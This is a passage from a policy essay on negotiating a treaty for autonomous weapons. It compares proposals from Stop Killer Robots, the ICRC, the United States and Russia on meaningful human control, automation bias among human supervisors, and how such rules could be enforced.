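This disagreement continued at the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. A majority of countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Anews reported that under the two-year mandate, the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that the month before, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations on an instrument.

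The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a rule that most support. Campaigners complained before the conference that some states had been doing this for years (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out their case). But consensus also has an advantage for supporters of regulation, since countries with advanced weapons are more likely to follow rules they have accepted.

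### A treaty rule on engagement

*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too broad, since a state can be responsible for an attack that no one controlled. But Coco's analysis supports a narrower version. If a supervisor's inattention can protect both her and her commander from prosecution, the law needs a duty that does not depend on what either knew.

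A treaty could place that duty on the state by requiring its armed forces to show that supervisors have time to consider each proposed target, to test whether supervisors notice errors, and to suspend a system when they fail to notice them. The duty would apply before anyone was hurt, and military lawyers could check compliance when they review a new weapon. These requirements would also make the meaning of "human control" more specific. Stop Killer Robots regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control, so a treaty that required control without addressing the bias would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

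Opponents of a special rule for autonomous weapons say that existing law is enough. The United States and Russia have both taken this position, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Opponents can point out that an army that lets supervisors approve targets without reviewing them may already breach its duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. They can add that a special rule might even imply that inattention matters less with other weapons. Supporters can answer that the existing duty does not specify who must check what. An army can claim that its software verified the target, and victims have no agreed standard for challenging that claim.

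Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A data-protection regulator can demand a company's review times, but few armies would let foreign inspectors see how they chose their targets. A state accused of breaking the rule could say its supervisors were attentive and the records were secret. The rule might still influence training and procurement, but mainly in armies that try to obey the law.

The time available also limits what a treaty can require. No one can study each of several missiles in the seconds before they reach a ship, and a rule that demanded it would leave the crew unable to defend themselves. A treaty could require a person to consider each target when there is time, and otherwise to decide beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may fire. States would then have an incentive to claim that every case was urgent, so the exception would have to be narrow, perhaps covering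 only defence against incoming weapons.

Sceptics of human vigilance would object that a rule on engagement might help dangerous weapons gain approval. The ICRC's proposals rely much less on attention. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers have used temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while they are using it but not once it has gone back to carrying civilians, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the change. If the weapon is banned from attacking buses, the passengers are safer even when the supervisor isn't paying attention.

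Such limits have a military drawback, because an army could not use these weapons against enemy soldiers or against civilian objects that the enemy has put to military use. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, in which case some restrictions might also lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC answers that it can hardly imagine a realistic battlefield where weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

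| Proposal | Closest position | What happens if the supervisor stops looking |
|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses its own form of control (Russia) | The power view, if a state settles for a stop button | No further breach unless an existing rule is broken |
| Limits on missions, training and measures against bias (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) | The arrangement view | The limits still apply, and the state should have tried to prevent the lapse |
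| Meaningful human control as a condition of use (Stop Killer Robots) | The engagement view | The weapon may no longer be under the required control |
| No targeting of people, and only objects military by nature (ICRC) | The sceptical view | The limits still protect many civilians |

The match is not exact, because Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people and the ICRC also wants human control. The United States was willing to work with most of the measures on testing, training and bias as ways of obeying existing law, a position close to the arrangement view but without a new duty. The campaigners' condition and the ICRC's limits could both apply to weapons that leave time to consider each target. The limits would reduce the harm from a supervisor's lapse, and the condition would give the army a reason to prevent one.

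Even a strong treaty might not apply to the officers who allegedly spent 20 seconds on each target. The talks concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The chair stressed before adoption that what matters is what a system can do. The rules could therefore cover a Patriot that can fire by itself, even when its crew approves every shot. They probably would not cover a program that only adds names to a list of targets for people to approve and pilots to bomb, although its supervisor may be just as complacent.
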